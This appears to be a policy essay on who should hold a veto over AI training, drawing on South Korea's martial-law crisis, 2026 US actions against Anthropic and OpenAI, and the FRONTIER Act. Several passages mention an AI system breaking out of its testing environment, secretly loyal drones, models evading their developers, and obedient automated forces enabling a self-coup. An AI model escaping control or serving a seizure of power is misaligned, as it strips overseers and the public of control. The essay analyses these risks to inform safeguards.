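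OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) explains that parliament could demand that the president cancel the declaration of martial law but could not veto it. The vote therefore did not end martial law by itself, and much depended on the soldiers. OPB reports that the military was reluctant to use force, partly because of the memory of May 1980, when the army killed protesters in Gwangju. GIGA gives the military less credit for the outcome than it gives the opposition and the public. It reports that some personnel refused orders or stalled, but significant parts of the deployed units obeyed, and that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

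On either account, the lawmakers needed those two and a half hours. Automated units might have denied them that time by arriving promptly and sealing the building, without firing on anyone.

The courts took much longer. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove him, with three of its nine seats vacant. When the acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill them, the Assembly impeached him too, and his replacement filled two. Meanwhile, Yoon stayed in his residence, where hundreds of Presidential Security Service agents blocked the first attempt to arrest him. Investigators detained him on 15 January 2025. After a court extended his detention, his supporters stormed the courthouse and searched for the judge responsible. He left detention on 8 March. On 4 April the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him, ruling that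 his decree had violated constitutional procedure and disregarded the Assembly's right to request an end to martial law. The criminal case against him continued separately.

A few hundred loyal guards held off the investigators for about two weeks. In a country with automated forces, a president could have many more guards, and the threat of prosecution would not deter them.

### Four uses of a captured key

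In the Forethought scenarios, the head of state concentrates AI development by openly creating an agency. A leader who controls the keyholder could achieve much of the same result through a series of separate licensing decisions. Either way, he would still have to get the resulting systems into the army or the ministries, since approving their training does not put them there.

A head of government could start by refusing training runs to companies he distrusts. This removes competitors whose systems could help his opponents or expose hidden flaws in the systems he uses. Refusal gives him no new capability, however, so he also needs at least one developer that keeps advancing. Delay may work as well as refusal. Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), an essay on the US government's growing control over AI, expects security officials who see models before release to find that they can "slow-roll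 the evals" without formally intervening. If AI research speeds up as sharply as Davidson and colleagues think possible, a delay of a few months could put a rival years behind. But the refused companies keep the models they already have and can improve them without a large run. They can also sue, and foreign developers do not need his permission.

The same leader could approve only a loyal company's runs. This would work only if the company were good enough to reach the frontier and its executives and engineers stayed willing as the purpose became clearer. The government could then eventually claim that it buys from the company because nobody else makes anything comparable. The arrangement is also dangerous for the leader, because with no rival able to audit the company's models, he could not rule out that its chief executive had made them secretly loyal to himself. A rule that the armed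 forces must buy from several independent developers would obstruct the plan if the legislature enforced it before the other developers fell too far behind. Engineers who resigned or went to the press could stop it sooner.

A president could also use the veto less openly, by trading approval for favours. His office might ask the company for a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and for no record of how his staff use it. Or it might ask the company to change its model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave, so that the government's version puts presidential instructions above legal objections. Special access would help the president plan, but he would still need people to carry out the plan. A changed specification would help him only once officials had deployed the model widely. Companies can refuse, but they would lose approval for the run. Published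 specifications would make the change visible, and so would usage logs kept outside the president's control. This may be the hardest abuse to detect, because a company that has made a bargain, unlike one that has been refused, has no reason to complain.

Finally, the leader could exempt the government's own projects. A licensing law might leave out national security work, or the keyholder might approve it without scrutiny. The state could then train whatever models it liked while companies waited for consent. The leader would need chips, electricity, billions of dollars and researchers, most of whom work for the companies, so he would probably hire one of those companies. The legislature can refuse the money or require government training runs to have a licence, but a licence requirement achieves little if the official who grants licences answers to the leader. If the keyholder also refused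 everyone else, the government would have a national monopoly without a law that nationalised anything.

### How much the key adds

Some argue that the veto matters little because a head of government who wants to seize power already has better tools. Yoon had special forces, intelligence units and a martial law statute, and did not need control over computing. Governments can also buy AI. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the US military reportedly used Claude in its raid to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for targeting in Iran, and a recent executive order gives parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

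Leicht's account of American law supports this side. He suggests that a president could turn an AI company into a quasi-governmental body by using export controls, arms-trade rules and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in the name of national defence. He also thinks developers already accept informal requests, partly because they fear what would happen if they refused. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that this fear is justified. If a president can do this without a licensing law, the law may not add much to the president's power.

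The other side points out that the familiar tools of a self-coup are conspicuous and need many people's cooperation. Yoon's declaration of martial law brought crowds to the Assembly within hours because it was clearly not routine business. A letter asking a company for further safety evidence would draw no crowds. One official can send it, and it may be lawful. A veto also applies to training, which determines who will own the next generation of systems, while export controls and procurement apply mainly to finished products. If AI can one day replace the people whose cooperation a self-coup needs, control over who may build it would be more useful to a leader attempting one than additional troops.

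The two arguments concern different stages. A key adds little to a leader's immediate ability to punish a company or use force. It adds more to his ability to hold particular companies back over several years, because the alternative, an emergency order, would have to survive public attention for all that time. How much more depends on whether AI becomes as capable as Davidson and colleagues assume. If it never becomes able to replace soldiers and officials, a captured key is mostly a means of favouritism and corruption, which would be serious, but the leader would still have to persuade the army to support him.

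A licensing law might leave a president with less power than he has now. Leicht wants Congress to pass AI legislation soon because a statute could limit rule by executive decree and make officials hesitate before overreaching. Davidson and colleagues also include a government power to approve dangerous AI projects among their safeguards, to divide authority between companies and the state. The law would reduce a president's power only if it required the government to publish its reasons and meet deadlines, and restricted the older powers a president could use instead of the veto. A law that only added a veto to those older powers would support the critics' case.

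### Dividing control within the state

Leicht expects national governments to take control of frontier AI regardless of what anyone prefers, so he wants to spread that control. Within the executive, he wants civilian agencies to keep a role alongside the intelligence services. Once the important facts are classified, the agencies that hold them can argue that only they are qualified to decide. He also favours protecting whistleblowers and creating an investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an accident but cannot regulate.

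Leicht would rather Congress pass an imperfect law now than a better one after a crisis, because it tends to hand the executive more power when it legislates in a hurry. His example is the PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also wants evaluators outside government who are independent and good enough that officials cannot claim a monopoly on expertise. Leicht concedes that none of these measures would hold under "the most adversarial circumstances". They suit officials who take control reluctantly, not a president planning a self-coup.

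Rules on the government's own use of AI address the later steps, when a leader tries to use obedient systems. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the department could rescind it at any time. Forethought proposes laws that would limit how much autonomous force one person can command, require several people to authorise its use, and restrict where the weapons can operate. Davidson and colleagues suggest a court veto over unlawful orders to large groups of weapons, and off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement. More speculatively, they suggest forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

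Forethought also proposes that agencies log their use of AI and automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. Congress could attach such provisions to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. Forethought accepts that some rules would slow AI adoption, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

Another of its proposals is law-following AI, which would obey the law even when an official ordered otherwise. Yoon's decree shows how hard this would be to specify. He was the lawful president and cited a real statute, and the Constitutional Court took until April to rule against him. A robot at the Assembly's gates would have had to decide within minutes whether the decree was legal. A narrower rule, that no system may keep legislators out of their own building, would have been easier to apply that night. But someone would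 have had to think of it beforehand, and the president's appointees would have had to leave it in place.

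## Approval power used as political leverage over companies

An official who holds a veto can win concessions from a company without planning a self-coup or ever refusing a permit. The official needs a standard vague enough to justify almost any delay, such as "risk to national security". The company must be losing money while it waits and have nowhere else to apply, and the courts must be too slow to prevent serious losses.

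Suppose a developer has bought $10 billion of chips that will be obsolete in five years. Spread evenly, that is about $5.5 million a day, so a three-month delay costs roughly $500 million if the chips stand idle. The company could reduce the loss by renting them out or using them to serve customers, but its rivals would still be training new models. If an official hints that the application would move faster if the company dropped a lawsuit worth $100 million, dropping it looks cheap. The official loses nothing by waiting, and a judge has little to overturn while the application is under review, because nobody has refused it.

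The United States has no veto over training runs to use as political leverage, but in 2026 the Trump administration used other powers over AI companies with much the same effect.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence, wherever they were. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality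 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CNA reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But Congress has never passed a law requiring approval to release an AI model.

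The administration and Anthropic disagree about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's case as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

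Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon's researchers also got the model to write code exploiting one vulnerability, a detail missing from the company's first statement. Anthropic then tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

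Those tests come from an interested party, but Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Unless officials had undisclosed evidence, the danger looks smaller than Sacks described.

To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government evaluators earlier access to future models, share its threat reports before publishing them, set aside computing power for government testing and research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's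 return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic describes these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work.

A sensible regulator might have asked for all of this. But Anthropic was negotiating while its best products were offline, and no statute limited what Commerce could ask for in return, so an official with worse intentions could have used the same three weeks to make different demands.

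Because the order covered only finished models, Anthropic kept the weights and could continue training successors, though its foreign staff could not use the two models for this. Switching off Fable 5 annoyed customers around the world, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A veto over training would put less pressure on the government to settle, because customers would not lose a model they already used.

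### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Export controls had not previously applied to these models.

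Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. But it did not identify any such use, and it applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model.

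American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights of a controlled model would probably count as a release, but a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

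Its best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a huge number of another model's answers to acquire some of that model's abilities. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules already exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

Rozenshtein thinks the government's legal framework is at least plausible on its face. Some answers, such as instructions for attack software, might be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already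 clearly covered it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not require their formal consent. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order rested on the government's own risk assessment and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

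Legion LegalTech, a start-up and Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that the company claimed each day without the model eroded its ability to survive.

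Access returned eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The court therefore never ruled on whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce can make the same argument again.

### A request instead of an order

In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. CNA and DW report that it did so at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

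An executive order of 2 June on early government access to frontier models relies on developers to volunteer. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The bureau had already used this power once, and his answer suggested that he expected other companies to take that into account.

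OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's worries, and no public evidence shows that anyone threatened it. When a company complies with a request, a court has no order to examine, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company agreed with the government or feared it.

### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

The June letter followed an earlier dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

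On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to yield. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that could let an adversary sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, because the company was essential to national security. It is hard to see how a company could be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security.

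Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military. Formal designations under two statutes followed in March, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*) and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Officials later abandoned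 that claim because Anthropic cannot reach its models once the Pentagon has installed them. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he thought they were "very close" in their contract talks.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no statutory authority for the wider boycott. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

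The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the government on the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend that designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

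The DC Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the Act covers suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" software, and that the majority held this did not require malice. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a national security designation.

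The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the designation upheld in Washington stays in force for defence contractors, while Lin's injunction blocks the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

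As a customer, the Pentagon has a reasonable argument that it should not have to buy a system it cannot rely on. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's argument supports ending the contract, but it does not justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its own accounting.

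Anthropic held out against the threat in February but complied with the order in June within hours. Under the February threat, it would have lost federal customers and, by its own estimate, several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it could still have sold its models to everyone else. The June order forced it to pull its newest products from the whole market. A training veto would put a developer in a position closer to Anthropic's in June.

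Timing also favoured the government. Lin's provisional ruling came 17 days after the suit was filed, which is fast for a court, and the June shutdown lasted 18 days. Final rulings in the two designation cases took 171 and 200 days.

### Broadcasters, chip exporters and insurers

American television stations need licences from the Federal Communications Commission, which must decide whether they serve "the public interest". On 15 September 1972, Richard Nixon predicted in a taped White House conversation that the Washington Post, then investigating Watergate, would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its parent company had television licences to renew. Within months, challengers, some with ties to Nixon, contested the licences of the company's two Florida stations.

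The FCC renewed both licences and the Post went on reporting, but Katharine Graham, the paper's publisher, wrote in her memoir that defending them took about two and a half years and cost more than $1 million. The tape shows that Nixon wanted to use the renewals against the paper, though not that he arranged the challenges.

In 2025 Paramount needed the FCC's consent to transfer its CBS station licences in a merger with Skydance. At the start of July it paid $16 million to settle a private lawsuit Trump had brought over CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. On 24 July the FCC approved the merger by two votes to one, after Skydance promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC's published order includes these promises. Paramount denied any connection between the settlement and the merger.

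In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours. Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates, had already announced that it would stop showing the programme. It was seeking the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover at the time. The FCC had issued no order by the time the show returned the following week.

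In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China, in exchange for export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. In its quarterly report that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected at least 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment may have broken both rules, but Nvidia, the company best placed to sue, wanted the licences.

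The Supreme Court limited this kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that, after a school shooting in 2018, she privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Regulators may criticise a group and enforce the law, but they may not use the threat of enforcement to make others punish the group's speech, even when the violations are real. Judges should consider the official's tone, her authority over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences.

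An AI developer would therefore have a strong claim if it could prove that an official told it to cut ties with the president's critics, but it might wait a long time for a remedy. The NRA sued in 2018, and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision only let the claim proceed. In 2025 an appeals court held Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Speed is established, motive is not

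The Commerce Department forced two of the world's most capable models offline three days after their release, through a private letter that did not explain the danger. The Pentagon announced its penalty before it had written down its reasons. These actions show that an administration can act against an AI company quickly and with little explanation.

Whether Commerce meant to punish Anthropic can only be inferred. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein reported at the time that the government had no plans to control comparable models. But Amazon's report was real, and the government lifted the order once Anthropic had addressed it. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, which weakens the case that they were targeting only Anthropic. Political hostility may have made them quicker to act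 on a weak report, even if nobody invented a danger.

Two courts reviewed the much fuller record of the Pentagon dispute and still disagreed about motive, so rules for a veto cannot depend on proof that an official acted in bad faith.

### Safeguards that would have changed each case

| Case | Most useful safeguard | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Written findings and equal treatment | Commerce must explain why it restricted these models and not the others that could do the same thing |
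| GPT-5.6 | Published criteria and a deadline | OpenAI knows what it must show, and when it can sell to everyone |
| Supply chain designation | A chance to reply before the penalty, then prompt review | The claim about disabling Claude remotely collapses before contractors act on it |
| Post company's stations | A deadline | The challenges fail sooner and cost less |
| Paramount merger | A closed list of permitted conditions | The FCC cannot accept promises about news coverage |
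| Nvidia's payments | A right for outsiders to sue | Somebody with no licence at stake can enforce the ban on fees |
| Pressure on Lloyd's | A record of private contacts | A court can establish what the regulator said |

Written findings make it riskier for an official to invent reasons, though they do not prevent it, as the Pentagon's memorandum shows. Lin could compare the memorandum with the company's evidence and Michael's own email, whereas a judge reviewing the June letter would have had little to compare.

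Deadlines are harder to design because the rules must cover what happens when the regulator misses one. Automatic approval might let a dangerous training run begin because the regulator was overworked or deliberately slow, while automatic refusal would make the deadline useless to the company. One compromise would be to send the application straight to a judge, who would have to rule within days and would need clearance to see classified evidence.

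Because real emergencies leave no time for findings, a statute could let the keyholder halt a run immediately but make the halt lapse after a week unless the keyholder filed evidence that the run was more dangerous than others it had permitted. Under this rule, the order of 12 June would have expired on 19 June unless Commerce had filed that evidence. Anthropic wants something along these lines. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, and Amodei had called for protection against political favouritism days before the letter arrived.

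Informal pressure is the hardest to regulate, since a telephone call can have the same effect as an order. A law could require officials to log every contact with a company about a pending application, and could void any condition that did not appear in the published decision. The company would then gain nothing by agreeing to a secret condition, and could ignore one if it believed the official would not find another way to punish it.

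## A cabinet department as the holder

If a legislature creates a veto over AI training without designing a new institution to hold it, the holder will probably be a minister in charge of a department. Presidents and prime ministers choose their ministers and can dismiss them. In the United States, the Senate must confirm a cabinet secretary, but the president can fire one at any time without giving a reason.

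The most fully drafted American proposal for a cabinet department veto is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a frontier model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. One of the four, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

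### What the Secretary of Commerce could stop

Under Section 8, companies would not need consent to begin a training run, but the Secretary could issue a stop order suspending or restricting the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. An order could therefore halt training or apply to a model that a company had never released.

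The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much compute. A company might argue that an unfinished run below the threshold does not count yet, though the bill also covers developers who have "initiated the training" of such a model. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the bill would not cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

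An order would bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer carry on, including the owner of a rented data centre. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not get round it with a small modification.

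To issue an order, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
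- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" is a weaker requirement than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster could be years away. A judge might still insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

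### From a provisional order to a court

The Secretary would start with a provisional order. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issued it, but the Secretary could skip both steps by explaining in writing why the danger required immediate action.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding with facts and reasons |
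| Length | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | Within 3 days |
| Court review | None until a final order exists, apart from some constitutional claims | Federal district court in Washington |

Suppose the department serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, but the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary has chosen judges that evidence. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

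A Secretary could use a provisional order to stop a training run for 45 days, then let the order lapse without defending the decision in court. The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, well within that period. But the bill forbids a second provisional order against substantially similar work unless the facts have materially changed.

Courts could still hear a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violated the Constitution. It is less clear whether a company could argue at this stage that a particular order punished it for criticising the government, the argument Anthropic used to beat the Pentagon in California. American courts usually require very clear wording before they read a statute as barring a constitutional claim, which would help the company.

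Once the order is final, the company can sue, but only in Washington. The judge must set a timetable within ten days, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn an order that is unlawful or "arbitrary" but cannot replace it with a decision the judge thinks is better. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit. The company would at least have a written finding to challenge, which Anthropic did not have in June.

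Four congressional committees would receive a copy of every order, with a classified annex if necessary, and a report every six months on how the power was used. Section 8 does not authorize them to cancel an order.

### Whether a corporate power grab would count

The definition of catastrophic risk covers some corporate power grabs but not others, because the loss of an elected government is neither an injury nor property damage. A company could take power through propaganda, blackmail and control of essential software without causing 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage.

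A violent takeover could also fall outside the definition. If drones attacked a parliament on a chief executive's orders, he would arguably be providing meaningful human oversight, so the attack would not be one of the unsupervised crimes the bill lists. The Secretary would have to rely on the other two categories. A model that helped build a cyber weapon for hijacking the drones might qualify. Army drones secretly loyal to the company might also qualify, because they would be evading the control of their user, the army.

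The Secretary would still have to learn of the plot. The bill would require developers to report certain incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. The incidents listed do not include a model deceiving other people on its developer's instructions.

Congress could add the unlawful seizure of government power to the definition, but the wording would matter. Sanders and Casar's bill covers systems capable of "undermining the U.S. government", and a president might apply that phrase to any company that helped his opponents. A safer clause would name specific acts, such as disabling the armed forces' chain of command or keeping legislators out of their building, and it would have to apply even when the president was behind them.

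### The exclusivity clause

No federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under Section 8. A company could ask a court to block any other action taken on that ground. This is the bill's most valuable protection against presidential abuse, because the bill would limit older powers as well as add a new one.

The clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the action. A president could still use export controls or procurement law by saying that foreigners were misusing a model or that its developer was an unreliable supplier. The June letter to Anthropic mentioned national security without details, so the company would have had to prove that the real reason was a danger large enough to meet the bill's definition. The government would face stricter rules when it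 alleged a specific catastrophe than when it alleged something vague. A better clause would apply to any federal restriction on training or using a frontier model, whatever reason the government gave.

### The Secretary's advisers and auditors

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and receive incident reports. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but could ignore the advice. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no fixed term or removal protection. An Under Secretary who disagreed with a political order could object in writing or resign, but could not block the order.

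According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would have to hire a licensed private auditor with access to their unredacted records at any time. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, giving the Secretary evidence that did not come from the company's managers.

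The licensing rules in the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to prove their independence from the AI industry but not from the government. The Under Secretary would grant and revoke their licences. Revocation would need a stated ground, such as a misleading plan or outdated methods, but auditors would still know that their licences depended on the Under Secretary's judgement. A convenient report would be harder to obtain if several auditors had to examine the same evidence and somebody outside the department chose at least one of them.

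### A permit before training

The bill from Sanders and Casar would give a department much more power. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue permits for advanced AI development. Its secretary would have exclusive authority to decide what counts as advanced, using a threshold that could change over time. The secretary could adjust the threshold to keep the law current as algorithms improve, but could also set it so that one company's planned training run needs a permit and another company's slightly smaller run does not.

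Sanders and Casar's proposal would pause advanced AI development until the new agency had set up rules and a review process. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the agency without staff. Their summary provides for a board of experts with only an advisory role. The summary doesn't mention a deadline for decisions or a way to appeal them. Companies that broke the law would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

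Under the FRONTIER Act, every training run could continue if the Secretary did nothing. The permit bill would better protect against a company that trains a dangerous model before officials notice, but it would also make it easier for a president to decide which companies can train models at all.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part. It would not require permission to train. According to CongressDocket, the "adverse AI incidents" that the bill covers include scheming by an AI system and significant erosion of civil liberties, so its definition fits a quiet power grab better than one based on the number of deaths.

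The programme would also prepare options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to congress.wiki. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. A secretary who wanted more power over the companies would therefore write the first draft of the law granting it. Congress could reject the plan, but much of the evidence for judging it would come from the department's own tests.

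Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might not have covered the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the breach began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it is better suited to that case and to a company that keeps its strongest model for itself.

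### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. When the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, any that have not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

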